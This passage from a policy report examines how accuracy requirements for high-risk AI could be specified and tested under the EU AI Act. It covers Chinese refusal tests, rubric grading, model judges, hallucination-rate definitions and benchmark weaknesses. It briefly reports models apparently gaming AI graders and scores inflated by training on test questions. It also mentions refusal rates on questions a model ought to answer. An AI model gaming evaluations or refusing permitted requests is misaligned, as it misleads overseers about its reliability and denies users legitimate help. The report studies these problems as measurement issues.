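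| Test | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the listed risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
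| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests work well together. A model that refused everything would pass one and fail the other.

However, the Chinese figures mostly measure whether a model avoids prohibited content, not whether its answers are correct, so most of them are not accuracy figures in the AI Act's sense. Only two of the 31 risks concern wrong or useless answers, and the standard ties both to services with special safety requirements, such as medical information. Its clause on the accuracy of generated content requires providers to take technical measures to reduce errors but sets no figure.

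A model can also reach the overall pass rate while failing completely on particular risks. The bank needs only 50 questions on each type of prohibited political or discriminatory content, and 20 on each of the others. If four risks have 50 questions each in a bank of 2,000, a model could produce prohibited content in answer to all 200 and still reach 90%, as long as it answered the rest acceptably.

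### When providers write their own questions

Under the appendix, each provider builds its own question banks and writes the criteria for recognising the 31 risks, so it controls both the test data and the reference labels.

Whether a model passes can then depend on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, it scores 92.4% and passes. If half are easy, it scores 84% and fails. Both question banks could include the minimum number of questions for every risk. Using 1,000 questions limits chance variation to about two percentage points either way, but it doesn't make the score comparable to another provider's.

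The provider may also have trained the model on similar questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Its instructions for building the banks don't require the provider to keep the final test questions separate. A model could therefore learn to handle the 2,000 questions in the bank and still fail when users phrase the same requests differently.

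A pass shows that the provider has considered all 31 risks and that its model behaves acceptably on at least one set of questions about them. A failure would be more informative, because the provider could have made the test easy. One reason not to give everyone the same public questions is that developers would soon train on them. The standard requires monthly updates to the question banks, which helps keep them current.

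The result would be much stronger if an outside body asked its own questions. Government departments and third-party evaluators could do this, and the standard is also meant as a reference for them. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, doubts how far the authorities can enforce its stricter measures, because competition in China is intense and new models are released rapidly. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

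### What made the figures possible

Four conditions could explain why these rules contain figures when Article 15 does not:

| | HIV tests | Entry/Exit System | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and stable task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agreed reference labels | Yes, except in very early infection | Yes, with a few doubtful cases | No, providers write the criteria |
| Shared samples | Rules on what to include, plus some shared materials | One central database | Rules on what to include |
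| A body able to test or refuse | Notified bodies and reference laboratories | eu-LISA tests its own system | Government departments, with doubts about enforcement |

The Chinese standard contains an accuracy figure without fully meeting any of the conditions, so the conditions can't be necessary for writing a figure into a rule. They affect whether the figure means the same thing for two different products.

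A narrow task and agreed labels seem to matter most. Whether a blood sample contains HIV antibodies is the same question in every laboratory, and has been for decades. The EU's earlier *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* set sensitivity and specificity requirements for each virus, and in 2022 the Commission updated them instead of starting again. By contrast, what a chatbot shouldn't write depends on politics and can change quickly.

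Products can be compared even if manufacturers don't all use the same samples. Manufacturers of HIV tests follow the same rules for choosing their 500 positive specimens, but the specimens themselves can differ. They must also test their product side by side with a state-of-the-art competitor, which gives regulators the direct comparison that was missing for the rival eye-screening systems. Some materials are still shared. For example, a test for p24, a protein of the virus, must detect two international units per millilitre or less, measured against a particular international reference reagent.

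Sharing samples is riskier for AI than for chemical blood tests, because a machine-learning model can memorise a set of 500 photographs. An outside body would therefore have to keep the shared photographs secret.

Checks by an outside body matter most when the provider can choose easy test cases. The Chinese rules give providers a great deal of freedom to do this, while the rules for HIV specimens leave little, and a laboratory can still check the result. In the EES, the cases come from travellers rather than the vendor, but the agency publishes no error rates, so outsiders have little reason for confidence.

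Both EU examples also have a second check for the more frequent error, which may matter as much as the other conditions. A false HIV alarm can lead to another blood test, and a traveller whom the software rejects can go to a border guard. This makes it easier to set a strict limit on missed infections or accepted impostors, because the resulting false alarms do less harm. Where people act on a system's output without a second check, a strict limit on one type of error leads to much more harm from the other.

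### Which high-risk uses meet the conditions

Biometric identification comes closest. The task is narrow, the labels are usually clear, and an authority can refuse to buy a bad system. But accuracy figures would have to be set for a particular database size and type of camera, because recognising a person in a crowd is harder than recognising one looking into a passport scanner. Annex III excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, so some of the systems whose accuracy is easiest to specify aren't in this high-risk category.

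Some medical devices also meet most of the conditions. Notified bodies already assess them, and a specification could require a particular role, camera, group of patients and reference test. Eye screening for diabetic retinopathy is a good candidate, as the agreed goals in the IDx-DR trial suggest. A figure is harder to set for melanoma tools, because pathologists often disagree about early melanomas. A figure for thick melanomas would be easier to justify, but doctors need the least help finding those. Sepsis prediction is a poor candidate for a single figure, because its measured accuracy depends heavily on the hospital and on which predictions are counted.

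Accuracy requirements can also work well for safety components that respond to a physical quantity. If software has to shut off a gas heater before carbon monoxide reaches a given level, an instrument can supply the reference label, and a laboratory can repeat the test on every competing product.

Exam scoring and credit scoring meet only some of the conditions. An exam board could have several examiners mark the same secret set of essays and require software to agree with them about as closely as they agree with each other. That would be a usable minimum, although it would measure agreement with examiners rather than essay quality. Banks record whether borrowers repay, but they have no record of whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and default rates change with the economy. A regulator could limit how far predicted defaults may differ from actual ones among accepted borrowers,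 but could not yet set such a limit for all applicants.

A minimum accuracy figure is hard to set for hiring and welfare tools, mostly because reliable labels are hard to get. A single hiring system may also have to serve employers who want quite different people. Under the Act, providers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most Annex III uses. A minimum figure for these tools would probably have the same weakness as the Chinese one, because the provider could choose the test cases and decide what counts as a correct answer.

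The temptation to set a misleading accuracy figure is strongest for court tools, because arrest records are plentiful and look objective. A regulator could approve a tool only if at least 60% of the people it flags are rearrested within two years. The same tool could then pass in Nashville and fail in Memphis, because arrest rates differ so much between cities.

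## Systems that answer in free text

Language models are programs that learn to write text from huge amounts of existing text. A provider can build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A benefits office might use such a system to summarise an applicant's medical records for the caseworker who decides the claim. Two competent doctors would summarise the same records differently, so a tester can't compare the summary with a single right answer. But if the summary leaves out that the applicant can't stand for more than ten minutes, she could be refused the benefit.

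Testers can compare a free-text answer with a reference text, replace the task with multiple-choice questions, mark the answer against a list of criteria, or have another model judge it.

### Reference texts and multiple-choice questions

The simplest way to compare an output with an expert's text is to count the words they share. BLEU and ROUGE, two common measures for translations and summaries, are more elaborate versions of this. Suppose a radiologist's reference text is "There is no evidence of a fracture". The F1 score here combines the share of the output's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the output:

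| Output | Words shared with the reference | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| "There is evidence of a fracture" | 6 of 6 | 92% |
| "The bone is intact" | 1 of 4 | 18% |

The first output means the opposite of the reference and gets nearly full marks, while the second is correct and gets few.

A grading model can compare meanings instead of words. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge graded this way, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grading model should count "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. This works well for questions with one short answer, but a request to summarise someone's medical history doesn't have one.

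Multiple-choice questions on the same subject are easy to mark, but guessing inflates the score. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from m options, then on average

score = k + (1 − k) / m

On a multiple-choice test, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 70% on average with four options per question and 64% with ten. Answering "I don't know" earns no points, so guessing always raises the expected score. A more serious problem is that a caseworker gives the model a long file, with no options to choose from. The model has to find the important facts in that file, and a good score on medical exam questions is weak evidence that it can.

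### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met. For the benefits summary, a doctor might write ten, including "states the main diagnosis" and "states that the applicant can't stand for more than ten minutes". Summaries with different wording can meet all ten, which avoids the main weakness of reference texts.

The score then depends on how the tester combines the criteria. A summary that meets every criterion except the one about standing scores 90% if the tester averages them, and zero if a summary has to meet them all. The doctor could also give that criterion more weight, but the weight would be a value judgement, like the ratios used to weigh missed melanomas.

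GDP.pdf, a test from the company Surge AI, uses the strict rule. It has 100 tasks on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully passed 33.2% of the tasks. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 34% of tasks if its errors were unrelated, and its provider could truthfully declare either percentage.

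OpenAI's HealthBench is a large medical test of this kind. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). It contains 5,000 health conversations on seven themes, and physicians wrote the rubrics, which assess five aspects of the quality of a model's replies. A subset of 1,000 harder conversations helps distinguish the best models.

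Leading models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower than their average. They were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A good average could hide failures in emergencies, so a specification for a medical chatbot should set a separate minimum for them.

Artificial Analysis runs HealthBench with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grading one reply to each conversation, and the final score includes an adjustment for length. Without the adjustment, a model could meet more criteria by mentioning everything, even if a patient then couldn't find the important sentence. HealthBench Professional is a smaller test with 525 items. Artificial Analysis runs each item four times, with a newer OpenAI model as the grader.

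MLCR-AA, from the company Wisedocs, is closer to the benefits example. It has 60 questions on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance staff review. Three model judges vote on whether each answer is complete and free of claims that contradict the record. With only 60 questions, a model that gets 80% right has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%.

### Models as judges

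Artificial Analysis has each model attempt every GDP.pdf task five times, which requires 6,375 judgements. Paying experts to make these judgements for every new model would be slow and expensive, so a model makes them instead.

A provider can check the judge by comparing its grades with those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues compared four models with human graders and chose the one that agreed with them best. But a judge that marks almost everything as "met" can still have high overall agreement, just as a tool that clears every mole can have high statistical accuracy. A provider should therefore report agreement separately for criteria that the experts marked as met and as not met. It should also report how often the experts agreed with each other, since HealthBench-style rubrics still leave room for disagreement.

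A judge's errors matter much more under the strict rule. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets and wrongly passes 10% of those it doesn't. A model that meets 90% of the criteria would get an average score of 86.5%, which is close enough for many purposes. But if an answer had to meet all 13 criteria to pass, a flawless one would pass only about 51% of the time (0.95¹³).

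Judges can also be biased towards text from their own family of models, so Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies for Harvey LAB-AA, its test of legal work. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind but kept all three judges. HealthBench's single judge comes from the company that makes many of the models it marks.

Some models may also be good at getting high ratings from AI graders. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a good reason to have experts mark a random sample of the outputs as well.

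The judge also needs the right documents. The judge in GDP.pdf receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the source document. Such a judge could give full marks to a benefits summary that met all ten criteria but included an invented history of alcohol abuse.

Harvey LAB-AA has an extra step to catch such inventions. One model compares the finished document with the case file and lists statements that look false, and a second model tries to dismiss each objection. If any serious objection remains, the task scores zero, however many criteria the document met. The check doesn't cover citations to case law, so an invented precedent could go undetected unless the rubric caught it.

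In some tests, the judge only picks the better of two outputs. These comparisons can rank models, but they can't show whether even the best one is good enough, so they are of little use for an acceptance threshold.

### How a definition changes the ranking

The current version of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on subjects including health and law. Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct answers, i incorrect answers, and a questions that the model declined to answer. The test reports three measures:

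- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only those questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, a buyer could easily misread a rate of 50% as meaning that half of the model's answers are false.

In this invented example, two models answer 100 questions:

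| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 60 |
| Incorrect | 6 | 10 |
| Declined | 4 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 6 / 10 = 60% | 10 / 40 = 25% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 6 / 96 ≈ 6% | 10 / 70 ≈ 14% |

Model A gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate is more than twice as high.

Real models show the same pattern. The next table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

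| Model and effort setting | Correct, per 100 questions | Incorrect, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 12 | about 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | about 5 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | about 2 | 4% | 46 |

Among the four models, the more accurate a model is, the higher its hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 5.5, but has a higher hallucination rate. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate.

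The hallucination rate is still useful because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. Suppose a caseworker's questions are so hard that models A and B can each answer only 20 of 100 correctly. If their hallucination rates stayed the same, A would give 48 wrong answers and B only 20, so B would be the safer choice for these questions.

A limit on the hallucination rate needs a minimum accuracy alongside it, because a model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a model would also have ranked fourth on the net score among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

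### What else a specification must fix

A score belongs to a model in a particular set-up, and the provider's product may use a different one. The main things to fix are:

| Setting | Example from Artificial Analysis' tests | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident | Without this instruction, a model may guess more often |
| Tools | AA-Omniscience allows none | A product that can search medical guidelines may make different errors |
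| Input format | For GDP.pdf, the firm sends extracted text and page images, while Surge AI sends the original file | The firm warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly for this reason |
| Reasoning effort | Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high | More effort doesn't improve every measure |
| Temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is | Usually 0.6 for models that reason before answering, 0 for others | The same question can get different answers |
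| Judge | The firm replaced AA-Omniscience's grading model for the current version | A new judge may mark the same answer differently |

The specification must also state how many times to run each case and how to combine the results. AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, has 80 questions and counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right on all five attempts. A model with a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every question would score about 59% by this rule. Its score would be 90% if the attempts were averaged, and almost 100% if one success in five were enough. But if a model gets the same 90% of questions right every time and always fails the rest, all three scores are 90%.

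The strict rule suits the benefits office because an applicant's claim shouldn't depend on which of several possible summaries the caseworker gets. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience only once per model because the overall score barely changed over ten repetitions, but a stable overall score doesn't guarantee that individual answers stay the same.

A specification for the summary tool might read as follows, with invented figures:

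> The tool must summarise each of 500 applicants' files three times, using the same model version, prompt, tools and settings as in the product. Its developers must never have seen these files. For at least 95% of files, all three summaries must include every limitation that affects the applicant's ability to work. No more than 1% of files may have even one summary that contains a serious claim the file doesn't support. Two doctors must check each summary against the file.

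At ten minutes per check, this would take 500 hours of doctors' time. A provider would have good reason to use a model judge for most of the checks, and would then have to show how often the judge agrees with the doctors.

### When the underlying model changes

All this work can become outdated when the company behind the model releases a new version. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50% in October 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% in November, even though it scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. If a summary tool got worse in the same way, caseworkers might not notice, since a summary can look good even when a fact is missing.

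Under Article 15, the company that sells the summary tool is its provider and is responsible for the tool's errors, even if an update to someone else's model caused them. A benefits office that builds its own tool on a general-purpose chatbot can become that tool's provider.

This makes sense because the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it to summarise benefit claims. But the tool's provider may have little control over the model. The provider can reduce the risk by contracting for a fixed version and for notice before the developer withdraws it. Before switching, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same files, including some it hasn't used before, and compare the results.

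The provider also can't rely on the developer's published scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI raised some of the model's scores after launch and kept changing others. Even an unchanged score would describe only the model, but the Act requires the provider to declare the accuracy of the whole system.

### The draft standard for language systems

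International standards bodies are working on common rules for these tests. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page describes ISO/IEC 23282, a draft international and European standard on evaluating language systems. The draft covers how to choose evaluation methods, carry them out and interpret the results. It includes numerical metrics and other methods, and sets requirements for implementing the metrics and for the technical resources used in an evaluation.

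A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 23281, describes the tasks themselves. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), it identifies competing names for language tasks and different versions of the same task. This could help buyers, because one provider's "summary" may list diagnoses while another's may assess what the applicant can do.

The published scope of ISO/IEC 23282 covers methods and doesn't mention minimum scores. If the final standard keeps to that scope, providers could use it to report their results in comparable ways, but someone else would still have to decide how many omissions a benefits office can accept.

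## What makes a benchmark good enough to rely on

Even with common testing methods, each provider still has to find its own test cases. A benchmark supplies the cases, the correct answers and a scoring rule, so two providers can run the same test. Under Article 15(2), the European Commission must encourage benchmarks, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities, but it doesn't have to build or approve one, and the article sets no deadline.

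### Work on benchmarks so far

The work published by late 2026 is mostly research, and much of it concerns general-purpose models, not high-risk systems. A good deal of the work comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, which the Commission describes as "currently looking into AI benchmarking methodologies". *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the JRC, proposes using safety benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises an article by staff of the JRC and the EU's AI Office on how much testing of such models is proportionate.

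EURAMET, the association of Europe's national metrology institutes, is at an earlier stage. Its *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science* announces a workshop, provisionally planned for autumn 2026, on common measures for assessing AI. The results will feed into a 2027 call for research to support future standards. Projects under that call will probably finish after Article 15 starts to apply in December 2027. None of these publications offers a test that a maker of recruitment software could use.

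The JRC's most relevant contribution is a review of studies that criticise benchmarks, about 110 of them according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025). Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, group the criticisms into nine reasons for caution:

1. Poor collection, labelling and documentation of the test data
2. Weak construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what its makers say it measures
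3. Neglect of the social setting in which people will use the system
4. Narrow scope, with most tests covering only text and mainly English
5. Commercial pressure to publish high scores
6. Gaming, including training on the test questions
7. Trust in a test because it is famous
8. Rapid progress, which soon makes tests too easy
9. Risks that nobody has thought to test for

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't be the main way to assure policymakers that AI is safe. But they deliberately collected papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

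### Whether a benchmark measures the right thing

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on data that were easy to get. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately well.

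A benchmark built from convenient data can mislead even when every answer in it is correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle larger, messier numbers. A tool that calculates benefit payments would have to handle many such numbers.

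One way to check construct validity is to compare how different tests rank models. Two tests of the same ability should rank them in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

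BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A provider of hiring software that cited it as evidence of fair treatment might mostly be showing that its underlying model reasons well.

Desai and colleagues also found that sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. When they classified formats only by whether a language model graded the test, sharing a subject no longer helped predict agreement. Two tests with different names may therefore partly measure the same skill at satisfying a grading model.

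The individual tests may still be good despite these results. "Bias" may cover several unrelated things, in which case good tests of it would disagree. A model's general ability may also raise its scores on every reasoning and knowledge test. But the method clearly separated tests of whether models refuse harmful requests from tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, so it can detect a real distinction when there is one.

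Narrow medical tests can have the same fault. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that seemed very good at detecting collapsed lungs. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the classifier had learned to detect the drain. Without those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. The original score was a poor measure of how well the classifier worked on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

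### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even a well-chosen question is useless if the official answer is wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark from Google researchers, shows how much work it takes to check the answers. It contains simple questions that AI models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into families of closely related versions.

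The researchers began with 315 complete families. Four people tried the first question in each, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four got it right. They then audited the 251 families that had passed this human check and removed another 115, or 46%, because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or versions that had changed the task.

That rate is probably higher than in ordinary tests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and good models will be marked wrong on a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key, and that a model answers 90% of the sound ones correctly. It will miss 95 sound questions and, unless it happens to give the same wrong answers as the key, all 50 faulty ones. About a third of the questions in a test made up only of those it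 missed will be faulty.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a well-known test of expert knowledge, carried a similar risk because its makers asked specialists for questions that the best models could not answer. They have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to users' corrections, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Regular correction is sensible, but a provider then has to state which version it used.

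### Questions that leak into training data

Eriksson and colleagues cite early evidence from 2023 that training on test questions inflates scores. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming puzzles that a website had posted before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy ones posted later. They also cite an October 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with any report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

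Leakage can happen without cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the methods that raise a popular score and drop the ones that don't, so their models gradually become specialised in that test. They describe GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as generally valid but probably contaminated. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems.

As a precaution, a benchmark's makers can put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can filter them out of their training data, but Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) note in *BetterBench* that the makers can't force anyone to do this. Kelly and colleagues publish only 112 of their 544 questions and keep the rest private. The public questions rank models in almost the same order as the full set (a correlation of 0.97), so outsiders can inspect a fair sample of the test.

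### Scores near the ceiling

When every good system scores close to 100%, the remaining differences may be due to chance or to errors in the answer key. Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was hardly better than the median one. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, with margins of error of about ±1.5 points.

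Kelly and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure. They asked each question six times and calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
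| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is about 86%. The five models' scores span 12 points on the stricter measure instead of 2, but its margins of error are also three to four times as wide, so models ranked next to each other are still hard to tell apart.

Unpredictability explains only part of the gap between the columns. Across all 18 models tested, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were on questions that it always got wrong, since it answered 97.5% of individual questions correctly all four times. In the instructions for use, a provider can warn deployers about a type of image that its system always misreads, but it can't tell them when a random error will occur.

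The researchers selected questions that make models fail, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models would be in an office. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Individual volunteers working without tools answered 91% of the first questions correctly, but nobody asked them to answer all four versions four times.

A benchmark can be useful to a regulator even if every product scores close to 100%. Every HIV test on the EU market, for example, must detect all 500 positive specimens it is tested on, which screens out inadequate tests without ranking the manufacturers. A benchmark that sets a minimum needs cases that an unacceptable system would get wrong, but doesn't have to distinguish between excellent systems.

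### Missing error bars and documentation

Reuel and colleagues scored 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, on a scale from 0 to 15. The average score was about 11 for design but about 6 for implementation, which includes working code and protection against leakage. Fourteen of the 24 had no repeated runs or measure of statistical uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy way to reproduce the published results, and another four allowed users to reproduce only some of them. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in a larger sample, where only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

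MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had the lowest quality score of all, 5.5, even though almost every developer used it at the time. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scored 11. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

A high score from Reuel and colleagues gives only minimum assurance. They gave every practice equal weight, so a contact address counts as much as a sound definition of the task. They also say that their assessment can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

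### Why a ranking doesn't show fitness for one use

A benchmark built to rank models works best when their answers differ, so its makers favour hard questions and discard those that every model gets right. A benefits office, however, has to process routine files too. They make up most of its files, and a mistake in one harms the applicant just as much as a mistake in a hard case.

In this invented example, hard files make up 5% of the office's work and the whole of the benchmark:

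| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on hard files (the benchmark score) | 70% | 60% |
| Correct on routine files | 97% | 99.5% |
| Correct on all the office's files | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Errors per 10,000 files | 435 | about 248 |

Model A wins on the benchmark by ten points and makes nearly twice as many errors in the office. It might still be the better choice if mistakes on hard files did much more damage, but we can't determine that from the benchmark score alone. Model A's first place also doesn't show that either model is good enough. Reuel and colleagues observe that most benchmarks can only compare models with each other.

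A benchmark may also test the wrong tasks. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study that compared what clinicians said they needed from AI with the medical benchmarks available. Most of the benchmarks didn't match those needs, and none covered the tasks that clinicians wanted most urgently. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that the established benchmarks weren't designed to measure the systemic risks covered by the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

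General benchmarks work well for quickly comparing a new training method with older ones, so the researchers who build them aren't at fault for this. The problem arises when a provider puts a score from one of these benchmarks in a technical file as evidence that its product is accurate enough for hospital patients.

### What a regulatory benchmark would need

If a regulator wanted to use a benchmark to judge high-risk systems, it could reasonably demand everything in this table, but some of it is expensive:

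| Requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| A precise task, with a list of uses the test doesn't cover | Experts' time, and a separate benchmark for each use |
| Cases sampled from real use | Access to confidential records, and many ordinary cases for each rare one |
| Checked reference answers | Several experts per case (the German melanoma panel made 6,336 diagnoses to label 792 lesions) |
| Evidence that it measures the right thing | Many systems run on many tests (about 1,050 hours of processor time for Desai and colleagues) |
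| Cases that developers never see | A body to hold them and run the tests, and less outside scrutiny |
| Repeated runs and error bars | More computing (3,264 answers per model for the 544 questions of Kelly and colleagues) |
| Code and documentation | Relatively little |
| Corrections and new cases | Permanent staff, and old scores that are no longer comparable with new ones |

In practice, the easiest items come first. Reuel and colleagues point out that makers could add some of the missing documentation without much work, even to existing benchmarks. Desai and colleagues have also published their data, so the maker of a new test can check it against that data by running only some of the same models.

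The test cases and their answers are likely to be the most expensive part of a benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test's makers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, an average of about $900 per question. A melanoma case would probably cost more, because it needs a patient, a photograph and a biopsy, while a specialist could write those exam questions at a desk.

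Keeping the cases secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in them. Publishing a sample, as Kelly and colleagues do, is a fair compromise if the sample resembles the rest.

A regulator doesn't have to demand the full list for every product. According to the Joint Research Centre, the *Science* article applies the EU's legal principle of proportionality in three steps. The steps are to check whether an evaluation gives enough information about a specific risk, whether a less burdensome one would give comparable information, and whether the information is worth the burden. Vanschoren suggests keeping the most expensive tests for models that are very capable or meant for high-risk fields. Both proposals concern general-purpose models, but the same reasoning applies to high-risk systems. For example, providers could test their own tools on a cheap public set of skin photographs,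 and only the tools that passed would go on to the hidden cases with biopsy results.

It is less clear who would pay. A provider has little reason to fund a test that its competitors can use for free, and Article 15(2) mentions encouragement but no funding. There is a good case for publicly funding the expensive parts, since they only have to be produced once and every provider could then use them.

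### Why an imperfect shared test can beat a private one

A provider's private test can have all of these faults too, and outsiders have much less chance of finding them. Desai and colleagues could show what BBQ accuracy measures because anyone can run BBQ. If a recruitment company had written the same questions for its own use, the problem would probably have stayed in its technical file. Private tests do have advantages, since they can fit the product's intended purpose closely and there is less danger that a whole industry will learn the same questions.

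A shared test also stops providers from choosing easy cases, which they can do under China's rules for generative AI. Every provider answers the same questions, including the easy and faulty ones.

The strongest objection to a shared test is that it becomes a target. Eriksson and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. A test that measures the wrong thing would do more harm if everyone used it, because a whole market could pass a "bias" test by improving its models' reasoning. So before a regulator makes any benchmark compulsory, it should check construct validity, meaning whether the benchmark measures what it claims to. It should still expect a test on the deployer's own cases.

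A few errors in the answer key are more tolerable, as long as the regulator knows roughly how many there are. Suppose 3% of the "melanomas" in a shared set of photographs are really harmless moles. The regulator could still use the set to identify a tool that finds only 60% of melanomas, but couldn't reliably use it to rank tools that find 96% and 97%. The weaker tool would score higher if it flagged the mislabelled moles and the other didn't.

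## Writing the European accuracy standard

The harmonised standard on accuracy would be the obvious place for the EU to make a shared test or a minimum score official. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for one in May 2023. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft, and outsiders can read little more than its title and a two-sentence abstract.

### What the Commission asked for

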